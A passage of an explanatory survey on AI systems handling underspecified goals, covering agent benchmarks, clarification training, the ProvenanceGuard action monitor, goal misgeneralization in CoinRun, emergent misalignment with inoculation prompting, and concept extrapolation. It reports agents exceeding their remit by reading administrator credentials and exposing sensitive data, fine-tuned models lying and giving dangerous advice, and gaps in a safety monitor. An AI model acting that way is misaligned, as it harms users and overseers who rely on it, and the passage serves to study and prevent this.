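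An agent that carries out tasks on a computer can also break a rule that the user forgot to mention. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares missing rules with other kinds of missing information. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

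The study tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and obeyed all the constraints in the complete version.

| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
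| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the request left out the goal, agents usually failed to complete the task, and they asked for information in almost a third of runs. When it left out the constraints, they completed the task as often as with a full request, but they broke at least one constraint every time and asked for information in only one run in twenty. They probably asked less often because they could complete the task without knowing the constraints.

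Nobody answered the agents' questions, so asking usually left the task unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete request. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. The second increase is small because agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs, about 65% of which would have succeeded with answers.

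The 0% success rate is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't deliberately follow a rule it has never seen. But an agent should have hesitated before some of the violations. In a closer analysis of one model in one harness, GLM-5.3 exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of the runs with missing constraints, compared with 0.7% of the runs with complete requests. In one task, it read a file of administrator credentials while creating a storage bucket, although it had created the bucket without them when the request was complete.

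How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

### Training an assistant to ask good questions

Developers can train an assistant to ask by starting with a complete request and hiding part of it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, a study led by researchers at MIT, does this for image generation:

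1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. The procedure hides between 1 and 15 of the details, and another model turns the rest into a short, natural request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user, played by a language model that has the full description, answers only what the assistant asks.
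4. The assistant writes its own full description, and a judge model checks which hidden details it contains.

The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers:

r = (1/k) Σ_{i∈H} χ_i(y),

where H is the set of k hidden details, y is the assistant's description, and χ_i(y) is 1 if y passes the check for detail i and 0 if it doesn't.

The assistant has 32 separate conversations about each request, and training reinforces what it did in the conversations that scored above average. If it recovers three of four hidden details in one conversation, for a reward of 0.75, and the average is 0.5, training makes the questions it asked in that conversation more likely. Training gives little credit for recovering details that are easy to guess from the request, because they raise the score of nearly every conversation.

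The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and it learned to ask better questions but not to make better guesses. With simulated users who answered every question, it recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, down from 14.8%.

The team then ran a preregistered test with 76 people and 456 sessions, publishing the plan before collecting data. In each session, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions from either the trained or the untrained assistant. The last two rows of the table show how much closer the final description and image came to the originals, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1.

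| Average per session | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Training roughly doubled both gains, but they remained small, and the team did not establish that people were more satisfied with the images. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but each question was about 21 words longer, so it is unclear whether this felt like less work.

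The assistant in this test kept asking new questions until the person stopped answering, so the results show that it learned what to ask, but not whether it learned when to stop. In the tests with simulated users, the team also let the trained assistants decide when to stop. They tended to stop too early and recovered a share of the hidden details that was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

### Learning when to ask

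*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to judge whether a question is worth asking. For example, an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline should ask when the user has to arrive, not which airline the user prefers.

CLEAT measures what a question is worth by running the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same simulated user. In some runs, the user first answers a particular question z. In the others, the agent continues as it normally would, and it may still ask questions of its own. The estimated value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

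ĝ(h, z) = Ū_ask(z) − Ū_proceed,

where h is the conversation so far. If the agent scores 0.8 on average after asking about the arrival time and 0.5 otherwise, the question is worth 0.3.

Unlike the value of information, this estimate does not assume that the agent makes the best use of the answer. In one test, a user expressed an airline preference as "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this into a search that didn't work, while the trained model found a suitable itinerary. The same question can therefore become more valuable as the agent improves, or less valuable if the agent learns to manage without the answer. Because these values can change, CLEAT keeps measuring them during training, and a small additional network, the controller, learns to predict them. In the finished system, the controller asks the user the question with the highest predicted value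 if that value is positive. Otherwise it leaves the rest of the task to the agent, which may still ask its own questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, and tested it on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions. The trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across both kinds, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. Its accuracy on the complete instructions must have been below that overall average, so it asked unnecessarily on more than 16% of them.

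Recognising that a request is incomplete is easier than finding everything it lacks. On the vague IN3 instructions, the system recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another benchmark, where a task could have several gaps, it filled every gap for only 34.9% of tasks. The same language model played the users and judged the results, so real users might respond differently.

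### Preferences that users have not formed

In all these experiments, the right answer exists before the assistant asks. The people in the MIT-led study could look at the photograph whenever they liked. In the tests described earlier, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instructed one simulated user to "know exactly what you meant".

Real users often don't know which reading they want. Someone who asks for a logo may have no view on whether it should look modern or traditional until they see a few designs. In that case, there is no intended reading for the assistant to recover yet, and if it asks too early, it may get an arbitrary answer and treat it as a firm preference. The MIT-led team and the CLEAT team both acknowledge that they have not tested their methods on goals that change.

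A draft may help more than a question in such cases. Wen and colleagues collected questions from researchers, who added the missing details only after reading an unsatisfactory answer. An assistant could therefore state an assumption, produce a draft quickly and let the user react, provided that the draft takes little effort and is easy to discard. A deep research report often doesn't meet these conditions, since the user may have to read all of it before finding the problem.

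Questions also take effort to answer. People in the MIT-led study could answer 15 questions per session and were offered a bonus for good results, but half of the time they answered three or fewer. The team had tried to prepare for this by training a second assistant with simulated users who could lose patience. With impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient ones.

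### Ambiguity that appears midway

In a long task, the answer to a clarifying question can come too late to be useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs by giving agents correct clarifications at different points in their work. When the goal was clarified at the start, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. After the first 10% of the work, the same information barely helped. Information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. After that, any clarification left agents worse off than if they had never asked, perhaps because they had to redo work based on a wrong assumption.

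This favours asking early, but an agent can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't found. If a user wants an agent to merge two customer lists, for example, the agent might discover only after opening both that they give different addresses for the same person. Agents can reduce this problem by looking through the materials before changing anything. In one run of the directory-permissions task in AM-Bench, the agent listed its tools and read the policy, then asked which permissions the user wanted before setting any.

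### Checking actions against the request

If an assistant doesn't notice an ambiguity, a separate check can still stop it from acting on a guess. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built such a check, called ProvenanceGuard. Before an agent takes an action that would change something, a language model tries to trace the action back to the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier steps. There are three stages:

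- **The tool.** If the user says "request $30 from Daniel", the agent should not use the tool that sends money.
- **The inputs.** An amount of $300 would fail because nothing in the request supports it. An amount of $1,700 would pass if the user had mentioned owing two months' rent at $850 a month.
- **The interpretation.** If the user says only "handle it" about an unpaid ticket, the agent could pay the ticket, dispute it or ask what to do. ProvenanceGuard blocks the payment because the request does not single it out.

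In the third stage, the model looks for actions that would fit the request without seeing the one that the agent has proposed. This makes it less likely to simply justify the agent's choice. An action a passes only if

there is no a′ ≠ a that also passes the first two stages.

This rule is stricter than requiring an action to be safe under every reading. An agent asked to "clear my desk" would have to check with the user before filing the papers as well as before shredding them.

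She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models. On 148 runs in which an agent had acted without enough information or otherwise departed from the request, a simple prompt asking whether each action was misaligned missed 44.3% on average, while ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. A single prompt describing ProvenanceGuard's three checks missed 14.7%, so most of the improvement came from having explicit criteria. On a second benchmark with fewer vague requests, the share of bad runs missed fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

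The effect on false alarms is less certain. On the first benchmark, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5% of the acceptable runs, and the simple prompt interrupted 10.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 34 acceptable runs. On the second benchmark, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of the runs where the agent was doing the task correctly, compared with 31.2% for the simple prompt.

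ProvenanceGuard does not check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It also skips tools that only read information, so it would probably not have stopped the agent in AM-Bench from opening the administrator credentials. Because its third stage relies on a language model to generate the alternatives, it can miss the intended reading, just as a set of trained heads can. If the model generates only one action, paying the ticket, ProvenanceGuard will allow the payment.

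## Does keeping several readings reduce goal misgeneralization?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned only one goal, "go right", and nothing in the new levels corrected it. An agent that still had "get the coin" as a candidate goal might have done better. The most direct test of this idea used the same game, with encouraging but limited results. Researchers have also tried letting the agent ask for help and changing the training levels so that the wrong goal fails early.

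### How much evidence rules out "go right"?

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied the share of training levels in which the coin appeared at a random place. They separately counted failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, and failures caused by the wrong goal, where it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Since an agent running to the right will sometimes bump into the coin, they also calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible.

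Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues spread coins over only the last 20% of each training level, the agent still collected coins anywhere in new levels. Like a labelled photograph of a cow on sand, such training levels make it unnecessary to keep several readings, but the developer has to suspect that the coin's position matters and be able to reward the agent in levels where it varies.

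Small amounts of variety don't always help this much. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another set of training mazes, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line on the way. "Find the line" and "find the yellow thing" fit the training mazes equally well. Only the developer can say which is right, so this is a natural case for keeping both readings and asking the developer.

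A proxy goal can also cause trouble when it only partly matches the intended one. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns rewards only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

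One agent can contain two different wrong readings. The training method in these experiments, PPO, trains a policy that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, the agent kept running right, even though the critic's estimate fell once the agent was past. Correcting an agent therefore requires both choosing the right reward function and training a policy that follows it.

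### Keeping two reward functions in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied ACE, the diversification method described earlier, to this problem. Their agent learned in five steps:

1. It trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right, and recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward in these levels.
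3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the one that showed success.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

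They compared this agent with three others. One was a fixed policy that switched randomly between three rightward moves. Another was a standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary levels. The third had both of ACE's reward functions but no human to choose between them, so it maximised their average.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the fixed policy |
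|---|---|---|
| Fixed rightward policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent did little better than the fixed policy, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava rather than to look for the coin. Keeping both reward functions produced more than half of the total gain before anyone chose between them.

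Averaging works well here because the two goals rarely conflict. An agent can usually get the coin and reach the end of the level. In the maze with the red line and the yellow gem, averaging would be much less useful if reaching either object ended the episode, because the agent would have to pick one and the average would not favor the right one.

The human choice added another 6.28 points. That choice gives the agent one bit of information about the reward, although Armstrong and colleagues say that it uses no new reward information in the new levels. By comparison, placing the coin at random in 2% of 100,000 training levels would mean 2,000 levels with a reliable reward. In a simulator, those rewards may take no human effort, so the saving in reward information matters most where people have to judge success themselves.

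### How far does the CoinRun result go?

The agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues did not measure how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from poor play. They show a few levels in which the goal had clearly changed, but not how often this happened. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

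The extra training makes the gain harder to interpret. The standard agent never trained on levels with randomly placed coins, so practice on such levels could explain some of the difference. A useful control would be an agent given the same extra practice, but with the "reach the end" function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues report no such control, and they don't report how much scores varied between training runs. Testing on 50,000 levels gives a precise score for each trained agent, but an agent from another training run might have scored differently.

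This was also an easy test of coverage. ACE produced two reward functions, one of which was right. If it had produced "go right" and "go to the wall", the person would have had to reject both, and the agent would have had nothing to train on. The researchers knew the intended goal and the likely proxy in advance, and a coin is easy to recognise in a picture. A choice between "give correct answers" and "give answers that evaluators accept" would be much harder to present in two images.

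ACE was proprietary at the time, so other researchers could not rerun the experiment from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues have since published a version, but they tested it on classifiers rather than agents. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

The experiment shows that keeping two readings can reduce goal misgeneralization in one game, where one of the two was the intended reading and a person could recognise it. The person chose only once, so the experiment did not test what would happen after a later shift.

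### Searching for the levels where the goals differ

A developer who can reward the agent correctly in any level could look for distinguishing levels during training instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with a version of the regret rule from the desk example. There, the situation was fixed and the rule guarded against the worst candidate reward. Here, the reward R is fixed, and minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the lowest regret on its worst level θ:

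max_θ [ max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ) ].

Ordinary training instead maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 out of 1,000 mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.999 on average. Training that stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible may therefore produce this policy. But the mouse's regret in the remaining maze is 1, the highest possible, so minimax-regret training would rule the policy out.

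The theorem described at the start covers the risk in ordinary training. For minimax-regret training, the paper proves that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

The proof relies on the model's assumption that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix of levels. If the policy can observe only part of the level, the smallest possible worst-case regret may be above zero, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers only levels that the search can reach.

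### Does minimax-regret training work in practice?

Real training methods only approximate this search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that choose levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, stores these levels and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small edits to stored ones.

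Both need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried using the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, which any developer could record. They also tried an exact figure from a program that solved each maze, which would rarely be available outside simple games.

They tested the methods in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of the maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests.

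Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to learn the intended goal in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with the exact figures did best. It performed well in all three games whenever there were any distinguishing levels, even one in 100,000.

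However, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it used estimated returns. Distinguishing levels in that environment contain few chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. If the agent has never done well on a level, its best past return there is low, and so is the estimated regret. ACCEL may then select too few of the levels the agent most needs.

The methods also performed poorly when distinguishing levels almost never appeared. Prioritized level replay cannot store a level it never encounters. ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

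This approach doesn't require developers to list candidate readings or name the proxy goal. But it assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that assumption fails when the objective is in doubt. In the earlier example, Alice wrote a reward with no penalty for lava. Under that reward, a robot that avoided lava would have high regret wherever a shortcut crossed lava, so regret-based training could teach it to drive through. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future methods treat the goal as underspecified in rare levels. A developer could then use the search to find difficult cases and ask a person to judge them, instead of trusting the written reward.

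### Asking a mentor for help

An agent could also keep its one learned goal and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, that chose the first agent's next action whenever it asked for help.

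They first had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, using five measures of uncertainty based on its action probabilities. For example, it might ask if its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. With each of the five measures, the agent did better than when it never asked, even if it asked very rarely.

But the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It ran confidently past the coin and began asking repeatedly only after it reached the right-hand wall. An agent with a single goal can be sure of its next action even when the goal is wrong, so uncertainty about actions is a poor indicator of uncertainty about the goal.

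The team then used an anomaly detector, a model that learns what training observations look like and scores how unusual a new one is. They applied it to the raw images and to the agent's internal representation of them. Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, though the one using raw images helped only slightly.

When the agent asked equally often, random requests did significantly better than the uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests probably helped because they were spread through the level, so the mentor could steer the agent before it passed the coin.

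Trinh and colleagues trained two systems to decide when to ask, using the test levels, to find out how much better an agent could do. Training on the test levels would rarely be possible in practice, but both systems did far better than random asking. The system that received the raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

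Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably did not include the coin. This fits the earlier finding that the critic's estimates ignored it. It also suggests a limit on keeping several readings. If a developer trained an agent first and then added several heads to its final layers, the heads might all be unable to represent "get the coin". ACE avoided this problem in CoinRun by working from the saved images.

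A mentor also solves a different problem from a person who chooses a reward function. The mentor's help improves one action at a time and leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so the agent needs help again in the next level. Armstrong and colleagues' agent needed one answer, which it could then train on. But a mentor can help even if nobody has listed the right goal, as long as the agent asks in time.

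### When fine-tuning data fits a narrow or a broad lesson

Fine-tuning a language model can raise the same difficulty. If the examples show one kind of behaviour in one kind of task, the model may learn either that specific habit or a general disposition that would also produce the behaviour.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that Betley and others found in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

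The training examples fit a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act with malice". Both lead to insecure code on every training task. A question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" distinguishes them, because only the broad lesson leads to a harmful answer.

Betley and colleagues tested two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests gave a reason for the insecure code other than bad intentions. The assistant's answers were the same as in the original insecure-code dataset, so changing the requests was enough to change what the model learned.

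Harmless data can be ambiguous in a similar way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It too became more likely to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. A developer looking at that dataset would probably not have considered malice as a possible reading.

### Why do models learn the broad lesson?

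A narrow solution may exist but be harder for training to find. Soligo and others compared narrow and broad solutions and found the broad one more efficient and more stable (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). This resembles the simplicity bias in image classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several schedules and searched for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved much better elsewhere. They found none, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but its result matches those for classifiers, where changing the random seed rarely produced a different reading.

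Describing the behaviour as either narrow or broad may also be too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it spreads by degrees. Using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, distance should have mattered much less.

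The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues converted datasets between advice and code while keeping the content the same, the code versions reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is fragile in other ways. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Developers therefore can't list everything a model might learn from a dataset just by reading its content.

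### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned the effect of context into a training method they call inoculation prompting. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after fine-tuning.

Their simplest experiment closely resembles the cow and camel case. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, so the answers alone gave no way to separate the two features. When asked to be a concise, helpful assistant, a model trained with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." answered in capitalised English 75% of the time. A model trained with an instruction about capitals instead answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation 96% of the time. A model trained without either instruction almost always kept both features.

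The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data, and did the same for data on reward hacking and on unpopular tastes. In all three cases, misaligned answers became much rarer in ordinary conversation, but the models kept the narrow habit they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. The instruction had to describe the behaviour to work. A similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code for users did not help.

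Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model. A model told to be malicious already gives insecure code a higher probability, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general. In terms of candidate readings, the data now also fits "act with malice when told to", which requires a smaller change than "always act with malice".

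That extra reading may explain the method's main weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the training context. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed almost no such effect.

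Even an instruction that contradicted the inoculation prompt could bring the behaviour back. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the inoculated models almost never identified as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The inoculated models did so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt, and some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt caused far fewer problems.

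Training a model on its own answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers. When they repeated that instruction in later tests, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the model had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

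### Can inoculation leave fewer triggers?

Several later studies tried to predict or reduce these accidental triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers were prompts that produced internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did, so a developer could use it to decide which prompts to test.

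*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a "stratified" form of inoculation using six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, although three of the differences could have been due to chance.

Another approach replaces the words of the inoculation prompt with a newly invented token, so that users are unlikely to type the trigger by accident. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested this against an earlier inoculation method. When users typed the ordinary English name of the unwanted trait, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned under the earlier method, compared with at most 8% under the new one. The new method did not work on every task, and on one family of models it also weakened a trait the developers wanted to keep.

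An invented token does not remove the problem entirely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one at an earlier stage of training, and every tested prompt containing the token increased misalignment. Prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms or negated the instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour.

These experiments show that fine-tuning data can be ambiguous and that developers can influence which lesson a model learns. They do not test whether keeping several readings would help, because the developer decides before training which lesson to discourage. An inoculated model may still be able to follow both lessons, but the wording of the prompt determines which one it follows, and a user can accidentally trigger the unwanted one. A direct test would train separate versions of the model on the narrow and broad lessons, then choose between them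 based on their answers to questions unrelated to code.

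## Does waiting to choose only move the failure to a later stage?

An agent that keeps several candidate goals can still end up with the wrong one. The set may leave out the intended goal, or the person choosing may pick the wrong candidate. Even a goal that was right in every case so far may become ambiguous again when the world changes. A sceptic could say the agent still fails, only later than it would have after ordinary training.

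### Three places to fail

Let c be the probability that the set includes the intended reading, and s the probability that the developer chooses it if it is there. Let f be the probability that this reading, although right so far, fails at the next distribution shift. The overall probability of failure is then

1 − c·s·(1 − f).

With the invented values c = 0.8, s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.32. The table divides this total between the stages and shows what would remain if the developer made one stage perfect.

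| Stage | Probability of failing here | Total failure if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The set leaves out the intended reading | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The developer chooses the wrong reading | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| The chosen reading fails at the next shift | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Poor coverage causes nearly two thirds of the failures here. Even a developer who always chose correctly would fail 28% of the time.

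Suppose ordinary training finds the intended reading with probability p and so succeeds with probability p(1 − f), where f is the risk of a later shift. Since this risk affects both approaches equally, it is no reason to settle on one reading early. Keeping several readings helps whenever c·s, the probability of ending up with the intended one, is greater than p. If p is 0.5, ordinary training fails 55% of the time, compared with 32% for keeping several readings. If p is 0.9, ordinary training fails only 19% of the time and is the better choice.

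The sceptic has a stronger case when a system goes through many shifts. If each shift carries the same 10% risk and the developer chooses only once, the probability of failure after ten shifts is 1 − 0.76 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.735. Later shifts then affect the probability of failure more than coverage does.

The developer could instead look for new readings whenever the old one becomes ambiguous, and choose again. If each new search and choice succeeds 76% of the time, as the first did, the risk per shift falls from 10% to 2.4%, and the probability of failure after ten shifts is about 0.40. But this works only if the developer notices each new ambiguity before the system acts on it.

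### Concepts that split again

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE and CoinRun papers, calls it model splintering when the concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to a new situation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he gives the example of temperature. The word once covered whatever made a day feel hot or cold. Its modern descendants include a quantity in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the sensation that neuroscientists study. The old concept does not determine which of these a person would want to keep.

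A simple image task shows why one choice may not be enough. Each training image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, also predicts the label of every training image.

Armstrong argues that the new images determine which of these hundreds of features are worth separating. If the new images pair a zero with a one, the top and bottom digits give different answers. If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, other features give different answers. A developer who has seen only the first kind of image and chosen "top digit" has therefore not ruled out "left half of the top digit", and that ambiguity can appear much later.

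Filan asks whether this process ever ends. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so nearly every day is new in at least one respect. A person's past wish for a high bank balance fits both "always high" and "high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then low". Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly, but argues that only a limited number of possible extrapolations are useful and acceptable.

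Armstrong also suggests that a system may not have to choose. It could combine readings conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to divide between two things, and each reading values only one of them. The sum

log x + log(100 − x)

is highest when x is 50, so each reading gets half. Adding the values without logarithms always gives 100, so a split that left one reading with nothing would look as good as any other.

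Filan objects that conservative combination can't work for a reading and its exact opposite, because no outcome is good under both. Armstrong accepts that such pairs are difficult and calls the method a placeholder for a fuller one. However, someone who really wanted the opposite, such as a low balance after a certain date, would probably have said or done something to suggest it. Without such evidence, Armstrong would ignore the reversed reading.

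Armstrong also expects strange readings to cancel out. Suppose a person has always valued a human life at 1. A reading under which this value suddenly drops to 0 seems no more likely than one under which it doubles to 2, and the average of the two is still 1. Filan replies that the ordinary reading and its reversal, 1 and −1, average to 0, which would leave the system indifferent to human life.

The result depends on how much weight each reading has at the start. Armstrong would give less weight to complicated readings and to those that conflict with the person's other values or the person's views about how values should behave. So the system still relies on a prior, much as ordinary training relies on a preference for simple rules.

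For some new situations, nobody has an intended reading yet. Armstrong says that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people would have to decide which rights applied to them, and past uses of the concept of human rights might not settle the question. A system that had fixed its answer in training would have made this decision on people's behalf. Waiting helps here because it lets people form a view when they need one.

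Armstrong sees asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems, and thinks getting the right reading into the set is harder than choosing it. But choosing can be just as hard if the person can't tell which reading is right.

### When the judge can be fooled

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show. The predictor may also learn facts that the footage doesn't show, for example that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To find out these facts, the developer trains a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity.

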